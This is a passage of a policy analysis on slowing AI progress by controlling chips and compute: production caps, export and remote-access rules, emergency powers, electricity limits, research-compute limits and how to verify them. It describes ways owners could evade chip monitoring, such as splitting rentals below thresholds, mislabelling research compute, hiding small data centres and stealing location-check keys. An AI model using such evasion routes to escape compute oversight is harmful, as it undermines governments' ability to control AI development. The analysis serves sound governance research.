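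OPEC, the oil exporters' group, coordinates production among governments that do not fully trust each other. Its members have often exceeded their quotas, because each gains from selling more while the others hold back. The third model, the US Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, paid farmers to plant less. Many took their poorest land out of use and farmed the rest more intensively, so harvests fell by less than the planted area. Chipmakers could respond similarly to a limit on the number of chips by making each chip faster.

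Scher and colleagues propose a stricter limit. Under their agreement, an executive council could restrict yearly production to what is needed to replace ageing chips, plus a modest expansion for approved uses. That is far below current output, because the stock of chips has grown so fast that few are old. If the stock doubles every year and chips last six years, the chips due for replacement next year equal about 3% of last year's production. Expanding the stock by 10% as well would bring the total to 23% of last year's production, so AI chip production would have to fall by more than three quarters.

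### What a cap does to the stock of compute

A looser cap, which simply held production at last year's level, would still make a large difference. Suppose the world's stock of compute is 1 and has been doubling every year, so that 0.5 of it was made last year. Without a cap, it reaches 8 after three years. If governments limit production to 0.5 a year, it reaches 2.5:

1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.5

This result holds only if the limit applies to computing power. If it applies to the number of chips, the stock grows faster as each year's chips improve. With chips that are 1.4 times as fast as the previous year's, the stock after three years is:

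1 + 0.5 × (1.4 + 1.4² + 1.4³) ≈ 4.05

| Type of cap | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Cap on computing power | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Cap on number, chips 1.4 times as fast each year | 1.7 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| Cap on number, chips 1.6 times as fast each year | 1.8 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| Cap on number, chips twice as fast each year | 2 | 4 | 8 |

If the chip technology loop raised the yearly improvement in chips from its recent 1.6-fold to twofold, the stock of computing power could keep doubling every year under a cap on the number of chips, as if there were no cap. The cap would therefore fail when the loop speeds up chip improvement, which is when governments would want it.

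The calculation ignores chips wearing out, which matters more over longer periods. If chips last six years, capping new computing power at 0.5 a year lets the stock rise to 3 after five years and then holds it there. That is still three times as much compute as before, so governments that wanted to keep the total near its present level would have to cut production well below last year's.

Computing power is harder to count than chips. The number of operations a chip can do each second depends on the precision of the calculations, and a designer can raise the figure by using shorter numbers. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that slow memory can keep a chip from using its full speed, and that large training runs also depend on how fast chips exchange data. But they consider these measures too complex and variable to be the main trigger for a pause. Leaving memory out of a production cap would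 be risky because, by Epoch AI's figures, the world's capacity to run AI agents has recently grown much faster than raw compute.

A workable cap could set one limit on operations at a fixed precision and another on total memory bandwidth. Regulators would have to measure what the hardware can do at full speed, because otherwise a company could sell a chip with some circuits disabled and switch them on after the chip had been counted.

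### Idle factories and breakout

A cap on the computing power produced each year allows fewer chips as chips get faster, so the possible jump in production if the cap ends grows over time. If chips become 1.4 times as fast each year, fabs would be allowed to make only 36% as many AI chips in the third year as before the cap. If the unused capacity is still there, a return to full production would increase the total stock of computing power by 55% in a year, compared with 20% under the cap.

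A country that left the agreement could quickly move factories from phone or computer chips back to AI processors, because they would already have much of the equipment. The first extra chips might be running after six to nine months, whereas a country that had to build factories first would need years. This difference is the main reason to limit new factories as well as output, even though a limit on construction takes much longer to have an effect.

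Scher and colleagues would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment more tightly than sales of chips because equipment can keep adding compute for years. A shipment of 300,000 processors adds compute once, while an EUV machine can support production of about that many every year, or 1.5 million over five years, if its owner also has the other tools, the memory and the packaging. The stricter rule is meant to stop a country from buying machines while it complies with the agreement and then leaving.

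A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would be hard to enforce and cite North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. A government determined enough to leave would be unlikely to surrender its fabs first.

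Safeguards agreed in advance look more credible. Scher and colleagues mention chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences, and switches that would let the United States and China disable each other's data centres. Governments could also place important equipment in third countries, which could seize it if the owner left the agreement. A simpler measure for fabs would be to store certain parts of idle machines abroad under seal. The owner could get the parts back if the agreement ended, but could not restart the machines quickly.

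Permanently dismantling spare capacity would give the most protection. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries gave up both their existing chips and the chip supply chain, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because it would also end the safe use of AI, and they expect inspections and the will to enforce the agreement to be enough. That is doubtful if large factories stand idle, because a few months' warning might give other governments time to impose sanctions but not to see whether they worked.

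### Objections and replies

A cap would reduce the computing available for useful work as well as for dangerous research, because the same processor can train a more powerful AI or help a hospital read scans. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up beneficial AI capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They reply that production could continue, people could keep using present AI systems, and regulators could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. A cap at last year's output would still let total compute grow to 2.5 times its present level in three years, compared with 8 times without a cap. Nobody can say in advance how much of the lost compute would have gone to harmful uses.

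Shortages are a more immediate concern. Officials would have to forecast demand in an industry where even the companies forecast badly, and a quota set too low would make AI services more expensive. Al Ramiah and colleagues reply that governments could adjust the quotas. A cap might ease shortages of other chips, because fewer wafers and less memory would go to AI. That relief could fade if chipmakers invested less after losing their most profitable business.

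Whoever holds a quota would profit from the scarcity. Suppose companies sell ten million AI processors a year at $30,000 each. If a cap holds sales at that level while rising demand pushes the price to $45,000, sellers earn an extra $150 billion a year. Giving manufacturers quotas in proportion to their past output would send much of this money to established manufacturers such as TSMC, or to designers such as Nvidia, depending on who could raise prices.

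Governments could instead auction the quotas, keep most of the gain, and spend it on inspections or on compensating countries that lose production. But companies that profit from a cap have a reason to defend it, so an auction would turn potential allies against the cap by taking most of that profit. New producers would probably oppose either system. Basing quotas on past output would leave Terafab with nothing, while basing them on planned capacity would give companies a reason to file plans for enormous factories before the cap took effect.

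The definition of an AI chip would cause constant disputes, because chipmakers could design chips that fall just below any threshold. Nvidia made slower versions of its chips for China after the United States set export limits in 2022. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that technical agencies set standard benchmarks, and Scher and colleagues propose that their technical body recommend updates to the definition. Regular updates would help with chips that are clearly meant for data centres.

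It is harder to decide whether a cap should cover chips for robots and cars, both of which Terafab plans to make. One reason to exempt them is that a processor inside a car contributes nothing to AI research. However, the chip production loop depends on robots that can build and run fabs, so exempting robot chips would leave part of the loop's supply uncapped. Companies might also take the processors out of robots or cars, or never install them, and connect them in a data centre. Governments could avoid most of these arguments by capping all advanced wafers, but this would also limit the production of phones and computers.

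Owners would also want compensation for factories they could no longer use fully. In the United States, they could argue that a strict cap takes their property, which would require payment under the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause. Scher and colleagues discuss using this clause to acquire AI chips, but acquiring fabs or paying for their lost output could cost the government far more. Blocking new plants would be cheaper than closing plants already running, which is another reason to decide on a cap before companies have spent the money.

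The last objection concerns countries that stay outside. Suppose one of them made a tenth of last year's chips, or 0.05, and the members hold their production at 0.45. If the outsider doubles its output every year, it makes 0.4 in the third year, almost as much as the members combined. If it can expand by only 20% a year because it lacks machines, it makes less than 0.09.

Both proposals therefore rely on controlling what outsiders can buy. Scher and colleagues would normally refuse them chips and chipmaking equipment, which also gives countries a reason to join. This works only until an outsider, such as China if it stayed out, has its own complete supply chain. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that their plan assumes international cooperation and political will that do not yet exist.

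Members would want protection in case an outsider caught up. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 let its members exceed their limits on warships if construction by a country outside the treaty threatened their security. A chip agreement could raise its cap automatically once outside production passed a set share of the total. If that share were too low, a single new fab outside the agreement could trigger an increase and bring back the growth the cap was meant to prevent.

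## Allocating finished chips and computing time

A chip speeds up the hardware loop only when someone uses it for AI research or chip research. Companies could instead use the same chip to answer customers' questions or detect bank fraud. Governments could slow the loop without reducing chip production by changing who gets the chips or what the chips are used for. Private companies now make most of these decisions. US export rules restrict which foreign companies can obtain advanced chips, but no government appears to limit how much compute goes to research.

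### How companies divide the supply

TSMC first divides its wafer and packaging capacity among chip designers, which reserve it many months ahead. A large customer such as Nvidia can promise steady orders and pay in advance, so a start-up may have to wait even if its chip is better.

The designer then chooses among its own buyers. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), demand for Nvidia's newest chips exceeds supply by so much that its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors in November that new export rules would not reduce the company's revenue. If one customer cannot have a chip, Nvidia sells it to another.

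Many of the chips go to cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which use some for their own AI and rent out the rest. AI developers secure computing time through long contracts. In October 2025, Anthropic signed a deal with Google for access to up to one million TPUs. The next month, OpenAI committed to buying $38 billion of computing from Amazon over seven years.

Finally, the developer's managers divide the compute between customers and research. This decision affects the loop most directly, and outsiders know the least about it. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which roughly $5 billion went to research and development, including training.

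Companies have already promised much of the coming year's supply. A government that wants to change these allocations could override the contracts by law, or it could regulate only new chips. At the recent growth rate, chips less than a year old provide about 70% of the world's compute, so the second option would cover most compute after a year.

### Export licences and the H200

Nvidia's H200 shows how detailed the terms of an export licence can be. The chip is two generations behind Nvidia's newest, and the United States had kept it out of China until President Trump said in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it. In January 2026, the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main conditions:

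- The exports must not reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau must not exceed half the quantity shipped to US customers for use at home.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.
- The US government collects a 25% tariff when the chips enter the country on their way to China.

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government takes its share of H200 sales to China as an import duty. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they pass through the United States on their way to China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If the tariff applied to the full amount, it would have raised $600 million. This is little money for the US government, but it gives officials a financial reason to approve sales they are supposed to judge on security grounds.

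The limit of one half is a ratio, so it does not cap the total. If American customers buy twice as many chips, Nvidia can ship twice as many to China. The rule protects the US lead in computing power, but it would not slow a loop that was accelerating in both countries.

The Chinese government restricted sales of Nvidia's H200 chips more than the American government did. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 chips each, or 750,000 in all, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. But Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports and that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia has since stopped the shipments without explaining why.

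An H200 has about the same processing speed as an H100 but more memory. The chips in Hong Kong therefore equal about 3% of all the AI compute that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025. Nobody can use them for research while they sit in a warehouse. Neither government appears to have planned this outcome, but it shows that a buyer's government can block a transfer as effectively as a seller's can.

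Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain off limits to China. Since 19 November, exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments monthly. According to Holland & Knight, exports to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, with an exception for certain companies that the US government has already approved.

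### Renting chips in another country

A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip can rent time on one in a foreign data centre. The November rule treats rentals above its threshold of about 758 H100s much like purchases. It applies to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

The rule also requires a licence when another party uses the chips to train or supply models for a restricted company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A data centre that bought its chips legally can need a licence later if it takes on such customers. WilmerHale says the rule makes no exception for American-run data centres abroad. The one broad exemption is for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

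To enforce this, the US government relies on suppliers to question data centres about their customers. If a data centre will not or cannot answer, the government presumes that the supplier knows of a violation, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres that already serve restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), but the rule does not specify the restrictions.

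Customers could still stay under the threshold by dividing their work among providers, because it applies to a single data centre or to linked ones that pool their resources. A company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers would have 7,000 chips without crossing the threshold at any of them. Those chips would be poorly suited to training one large model, but they could run many AI agents that each work on a separate design problem.

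The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. Kress replied that other customers would buy the chips, which is a good reason to doubt that the rule will slow the loop. If the chips go to a leading American developer instead of a Chinese e-commerce company's cloud, a larger share of them may be used for AI research.

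### The bills before Congress

Four bills would change these controls. As of early December 2026, none of them is law.

| Bill | Main effect on chips | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Blocks sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and limits remote access | Congressional leaders agreed to add it to the annual defence act, which has not passed |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Same |
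| Remote Access Security Act | Gives the Commerce Department clear authority over rented computing power | Passed by the House of Representatives, but not by the Senate |
| GAIN AI Act | Gives US buyers first claim on AI chips before any go to China | Removed from last year's defence act |

The AI Overwatch Act has changed as it moved through Congress. The House version that a committee approved 42 to 2 in January would have given Congress 30 days to block certain licences, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The 18-month ban comes from Eastland's account of the measure that leaders cleared in December. She does not list the Remote Access Security Act among the bills going into the defence act, although the AI Overwatch Act now partly overlaps with it.

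If the defence act fails this month, the bills will have to start again in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. They could still pass, since *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes support for stricter chip controls in both parties.

The domestic-priority bill failed, but it still matters because its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, is also behind the AI Overwatch Act. At a hearing on 3 December, he accused Nvidia of spending $5 million to defeat the earlier bill. A rule that puts American buyers first would favour the United States, which has most of the leading AI developers. It might help the country stay ahead, but a government that wanted to slow the hardware loop should expect the rule to speed it up.

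### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act would help governments enforce any rule about who may have chips. Its original Senate version gave companies six months to add a location check, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*. Exporters would also have to report diverted or tampered-with chips.

One kind of location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server whose location is known. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres from the server. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but cannot make it seem closer.

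The chip signs its answer with a secret digital key. Scher and Thiergart consider theft of this key the main security problem, because a thief could put the key in another device near the server and move the chip elsewhere. They expect most chips would need better tamper protection before a government could rely on such checks against another state.

Nvidia and other companies once argued through an industry group that tracking was untested and perhaps infeasible. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) outside the United States to use its location-tracking software. This could bring tracking into use sooner than the law would. However, Nvidia would be checking its own customers, so the US government would still need a way to audit the results.

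Even a perfect location check would not show what a chip was being used for. It could confirm that 10,000 chips were in a permitted data centre in Malaysia, but not whether they were being used to run an online shop or to design the next processor.

### Priority orders in an emergency

The US government could get chips and computing time ahead of other customers by using the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to accept certain orders and fill them first if this helps national defence. The Commerce Department runs the system for these priority orders for most industrial goods. A company that delays another customer's order to fill a priority order is not liable to that customer for damages.

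The power would cover Nvidia's sales and probably cloud computing, since the act applies to services as well as goods. Suppose the government ordered 100,000 processors for a national laboratory, or 1% of a yearly supply of ten million. Nvidia could divert finished chips within weeks, which would slightly delay deliveries to other buyers. The laboratory would need about another three months to install them.

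The United States cannot use the act to give orders to TSMC's fabs in Taiwan. It could require Nvidia to hand over chips that TSMC had already made for it, but could not require those fabs to start more wafers. The act does apply to TSMC's plants in Arizona, though many of their wafers may still need packaging or memory from abroad.

Priority orders only change which customers are served first, so on their own they do not reduce research. The act also gives the president a broader power to allocate materials, services and facilities. Before using it to control the general civilian market for a material, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. Reserving cloud capacity for defence might meet that test. An order to leave chips idle because AI was advancing too quickly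 would be much harder to defend in court. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, so officials should not rely on it for a long-term plan.

The Defense Production Act may be more useful for gathering information. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to require reports from developers of very large models, and the order also required owners of very large computing clusters to report them. Ansari notes that the order showed such reporting is workable, although nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a company wanted to hide something. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

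### Holding back electricity

A state that controls power supply or permits can delay the use of chips their owner has already bought. The Texas permit freeze of September 2026 needed no export law or international agreement.

If each processor and its share of the server use two kilowatts, a one-gigawatt project holds about 500,000 processors. A three-month pause on the project would keep them out of use for that time if no other site could take them. But if other buyers are waiting, Nvidia could send the processors to another state or country. A pause therefore delays growth in total computing capacity only if it covers much of the available electricity, or if the owner has already installed the chips and is waiting to switch them on.

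Texas can also act on data centres that are already running. A 2025 state law requires very large electricity users that connect after that year to be able to cut their demand when the grid is close to failing. The law is meant to prevent blackouts, and regulators could not simply use it to slow AI research. But equipment that can cut a data centre's power in an emergency could also enforce a limit under a different law.

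Federal policy is moving the other way. A law that President Trump signed on 3 December requires new data centres to pay for the extra electricity demand they cause or build their own supply. *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the law also shortens the time for environmental challenges and limits who can sue. A company with its own gas turbines depends less on the grid operator but still needs permits for them.

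A power limit also leaves the operator free to choose what to run. If a company values research more than serving its least profitable customers, it will drop those customers first, and the share of compute used for research will rise.

### Limiting what chips do

Governments could instead regulate how companies use their chips. The simplest step is to make cloud providers check who their large customers are and what they plan to do. Ansari describes a proposal in which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approached a legal limit, without looking at the customer's code. This would work poorly if each provider counted only the chip-hours it sold, so providers would have to share their totals with a regulator.

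In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes making access to large numbers of chips conditional on oversight. Developers would notify regulators of their largest training runs and later submit a risk assessment for approval. Data centres would send regulators anonymised usage reports, which inspectors would check on site. In one version, a regulator would also send puzzles to randomly chosen chips at unpredictable times, because a chip that answers too slowly may be doing undeclared work. Belfield estimates that such rules would need to cover only five to ten of the world's largest companies.

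Limits on training runs do not necessarily limit research. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require approval for training runs above 10^22 calculations and ban those above 10^24. A developer could still run 100 experiments just below the lower threshold, using almost 10^24 calculations in total, so the agreement also restricts research directly. A government that wanted to limit the loop without banning research would need to cap each developer's total research compute.

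Their agreement would also move all but the smallest groups of chips into monitored data centres, where inspectors would initially have continuous physical access. The inspectors' first task would be to distinguish training from inference. Scher and Thiergart suggest making training physically impractical by limiting how fast data can enter or leave each group of, say, 128 chips.

A rough calculation shows why limiting the connection speed could work. If a group of 128 chips produces a million tokens of text a second, at about four bytes per token, it sends out only four megabytes a second. Inspectors could limit its connection to ten megabytes a second. In a large training run, many such groups would have to exchange updates to the model repeatedly. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, one full exchange is two terabytes, which would take more than two days at that speed.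 Training normally needs many thousands of exchanges. Compression would reduce the delay, but probably not enough to make the run attractive.

This safeguard has a serious gap for the hardware loop, though. An AI agent that designs a circuit is doing inference, and its output is text, so a data centre that could not train a new model could still run thousands of agents that designed chips or wrote research code.

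Meters built into chips could count the calculations directly. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100 already has such counters, but its owner can access them through the chip's own software, so they are weak evidence against an owner who cheats. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. A total of five and a half to eight years would be far too late if the loop starts accelerating soon.

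Governments could also reserve compute for safety research or public bodies. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, for instance, gives researchers access to 5,448 Nvidia chips. These chips are valuable to universities but make up less than 0.03% of the AI compute sold by the end of 2025.

A reserve inside a company could be much larger, but it needs a precise definition. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured up to that point to a team working on controlling very capable AI. OpenAI has since disbanded the team, and *Fortune* reported in 2024 that it never received that amount. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, 3.3-fold annual growth in its total compute would have cut the team's share to about 0.6% after three years. A reserve meant to keep pace with a company's compute should be a share of its current compute, and an outside auditor should be able to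 check it.

### Research compute in a growing total

Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 40% of it for AI and chip research. If its compute doubles, it can keep research compute at 40 units by halving that share to 20%.

| | Before | Compute doubles, same share | Compute doubles, share halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Share for research | 40% | 40% | 20% |
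| Research compute | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Compute for other uses | 60 | 120 | 160 |

If compute keeps doubling every seven months, the share allowed for research has to halve every seven months to hold research compute constant. It would fall from 40% to 5% in 21 months. A law should therefore set the limit in units of compute. A fixed percentage would soon be too loose, and it would reward expansion because a developer could do more research simply by buying more chips.

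Research could still advance with a fixed amount of compute as algorithms and chip memory improved. The limit would also leave the developer with more compute to sell. In the example, the developer has 160 units to sell instead of 120, a third more. If it sells them all at the same price, the extra revenue could pay for the next round of chips. Because the limit could strengthen the loop through money while slowing the loop through AI labour, it works best together with a production cap.

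Defining research is harder. Chip design at a developer's own offices clearly counts. But if engineers at Nvidia or TSMC rent the developer's model, the developer would record their work as ordinary customer use. The limit would therefore have to cover customers' chip design too, or apply separately to the few dozen companies that design advanced chips. A final training run could count as research or as production. Since training accounts for a large part of compute, that choice alone could double the measured share of compute used for research.

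### Can anyone verify the share?

Developers often run research and customer work on the same machines, which lets research use expensive chips when customer demand is low. In the example, if customers leave the other 160 units idle 30% of the time, the idle time amounts to 48 units, more than the research allowance. Inspectors would therefore have to account for idle time as carefully as for work.

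Mislabelling would be easier still. To do 10% more research than the law allows, the developer would have to mislabel four units, or 2.5% of the compute it reports for other uses. After total compute doubles again, with research still at 40 units, other uses take up 360 units, and the same four units are 1.1% of that. A limit that succeeds in holding research steady therefore becomes harder to verify each time total compute doubles.

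Scher and Thiergart describe a form of compute accounting that could narrow the gap. The data centre keeps a register of its work, and a verifier reruns a random sample in a facility that both sides trust. The verifier then calculates whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a violation. Such a facility would be difficult to build because the developer would have to trust that its models and customers' data could not leak. Rerunning a job is also limited because it can prove that the developer described the calculation correctly, but not whether code for a circuit came from a hobbyist's project or a secret chip programme.

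Physical separation is probably more reliable. A developer could do declared research in certain buildings and serve customers from others, where slow connections would prevent training. Inspectors could then count the research chips and check factory production records to make sure none were missing. The developer would no longer be able to use its customer-serving chips for research during quiet hours. It could still send research questions through the service it sells to customers, so inspectors would also need billing records, and employees who report abuse would need protection.

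For now, a regulator could verify a large shift in research's share of compute more easily than the exact share. Developers have to budget research compute internally because their teams compete for it. A legal duty to report those budgets, with penalties for false figures, could probably show whether research took 20% or 40% of the total, but it would not reliably distinguish 20% from 22%.

### Fairness, power and outside suppliers

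Under the November rule, a Malaysian company needs a licence for chips that an American company can install in the same city without one. Malaysia has its own interest in oversight, and its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). A rule based on what a data centre discloses would be easier for countries like Malaysia to accept than one based on where its parent company is headquartered.

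Belfield proposes a similar system for countries, which could import advanced chips if an international agency certified their oversight of AI developers. The agency would also help those countries share in the benefits. This would treat countries more equally, although those that make or already own the chips would still have the most influence over the standards.

Whoever allocates scarce chips can determine which companies succeed or fail. The US Commerce Department can now approve or refuse most advanced exports without asking Congress, so The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes the AI Overwatch Act as shifting power to legislators. The department's November rule came from the Treasury and the National Security Council, so it is unclear who decides even within the government. A domestic limit on research compute would require still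 more discretion, because officials would choose between competing developers. Published criteria, a right of appeal and an auction for part of the allowance would make favouritism harder, though an auction would favour the richest companies.

When some suppliers withhold sales, suppliers not bound by the same rules benefit. The Chinese government supports Huawei, Cambricon and other makers of AI chips, and officials considered letting companies import H200s only if they also bought Chinese chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Some US officials had hoped that licensed sales would weaken demand for the Chinese chips. Beijing's refusal of the H200s suggests that it will accept less compute now to build up its own suppliers. Limits on China's chipmaking equipment will probably restrict those suppliers' output for several years.

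A research limit that applied only in the United States would also narrow the country's lead over China. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, so if both spent 40% of it on research, the United States would have about seven times as much research compute. If the United States halved its share to 20% while China raised its share to 80%, the ratio would fall to less than two. American officials would be unlikely to accept that without a matching limit in China that they could verify.

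## Deciding when to act as the loop accelerates

Public data do not yet show whether the hardware loop is accelerating. By the time the answer is obvious, some options will be gone, and measures that take a long time to implement could come too late. Governments therefore need to decide in advance what evidence would make them act, who could act on it, and how a measure would end.

### Options that disappear

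In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) describes 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He sorts them into four groups and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Owners deceive the systems that monitor chips | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | – |
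| Limits on training | – | Developers train across many small sites, or bans on research fail | Algorithms keep improving, or a new method needs far less compute |
| Dangerous models | – | – | A developer trains one, releases one, or releases one that can run by itself |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence, states refuse inspection, or nobody enforces the rules | Society comes to depend on AI, or alliances shift | – |

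Governments that had lost track of chips could still search for them, though Barnett thinks very wide proliferation might be irreversible in practice. A trained model is harder to contain. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so a chip limit imposed after a dangerous model exists has to cover small groups of chips almost everywhere.

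The problems also make each other worse. Better algorithms are more dangerous if many chips are untracked, because the owners of those chips can use the algorithms too. At the recent growth rate, a chip register started a year late would have to cover more than three times as much computing power.

Barnett advises governments to prepare now for restrictions they may want later. They should keep the chip supply chain concentrated and, at a minimum, let chipmaking equipment go only to countries likely to accept inspections. Small customers should rent computing from large data centres instead of buying chips. Governments should also fund monitoring technology and require AI companies to report what their systems can do. Washington and Beijing should begin exchanging information, such as the locations of large data centres. He considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold,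 so tracking new production should probably come first.

He expects no clear warning before a point of no return, so he concludes that governments should act early. On its own, that argument could justify almost any restriction at any time. It is convincing for cheap measures that governments can undo, such as a register, but much weaker for a production cap.

### When hidden sites become too small to find

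A policy reaches what Koopmanschap and Barten call its "enforcement breaking point" when it stops working. They measure this point by the amount of compute a violator needs. As that amount falls, inspectors have to find smaller sites and watch more people.

An inspection system has to keep monitored chips within the rules, bring new chips under monitoring, and find chips that nobody has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first. The other two tasks depend less on the size of a site because they concern chips that inspectors already know about.

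Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100-class chips. In the test behind this figure, a program that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Large sites need industrial cooling equipment that is visible from above, while small ones look like ordinary commercial buildings. Small sites are also far more common. By one estimate, the world has 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, of which only 335 to 1,325 are above 10 megawatts.

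The limit of 10,000 chips comes from a single study, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the test did not involve owners who were trying to hide. If owners did hide their sites, inspectors could not rule out undeclared ones with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Suppose a dangerous training run needs 100,000 H100-class chips today. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table shows how many chips the same run would need later.

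| | Threefold fall a year | Tenfold fall a year | 60-fold fall a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips needed after one year | 33,000 | 10,000 | 1,700 |
| Chips needed after two years | 11,000 | 1,000 | 28 |
| Time until 10,000 chips are enough | 25 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| Time until 16 chips are enough | 8 years | 3.8 years | 2.1 years |

Scher and colleagues would monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would regulate clusters starting at about 100 and about 1,000 H100s. All three thresholds are well below the size that satellites can reliably detect, so enforcement would depend on sales records, inspections and informants.

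Better chips would bring the limit closer, because satellite images show the size of a site and its cooling equipment, not its computing power. If the compute required fell threefold each year and chips' work per watt also rose 1.5-fold each year, the electricity required would fall 4.5-fold each year. The run would then drop below 10 megawatts after 18 months instead of 25. A faster chip technology loop would leave governments less time to prepare.

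If registering the world's existing chips takes nine months, the work has to begin within 16 months at the threefold rate and within three months at the tenfold rate. A new ban on lithography machines would take 1.5 to 3 years to reduce chip output, so it could easily miss either deadline. Tracking new chips from the factory would help sooner. Once every new chip is monitored, inspectors only need to search for the old ones, which gradually wear out.

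### Who can act without a new law

The US president can already control exports, re-exports and transfers abroad of goods under American jurisdiction. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a partisan opinion piece by amuse on X, argues that the president therefore does not need the MATCH Act. But the president might not use this power.

The Commerce Department can use this authority quickly. It filed its rule on remote access to chips on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster. The public could comment only afterwards. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Commerce Secretary can extend the licence requirement to more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Export controls can also affect AI models directly. In 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for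 several weeks while the company complied with export controls, Fortune (2026) reports.

These powers do not apply to chips that stay inside the United States. The government has used the Defense Production Act to impose a reporting requirement there before, but a cap on domestic chip output would probably need a new act of Congress.

Other governments control other parts of the supply chain. The Netherlands can refuse licences for ASML's machines, and Beijing has already held back imports of Nvidia's H200. Coordinating these powers takes time. After the United States tightened its equipment controls in October 2022, Japan's new licence rules took nine months to come into force and the Dutch ones took 11.

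Agreement on the next step looks harder. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that in November the Dutch trade minister, objecting to the MATCH Act, told parliament that his country "will not have its policies dictated to it". Governments that want allies to respond to the same trigger should negotiate that trigger with them first.

### Two years of American decisions

The Biden administration updated its chip controls every year from October 2022. The last of these updates was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), published that December. In mid-2026, ChinaTalk found no substantive update to the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment since then. However, the bureau did issue a foundry rule in January 2025 that tightened the checks on who orders advanced chips.

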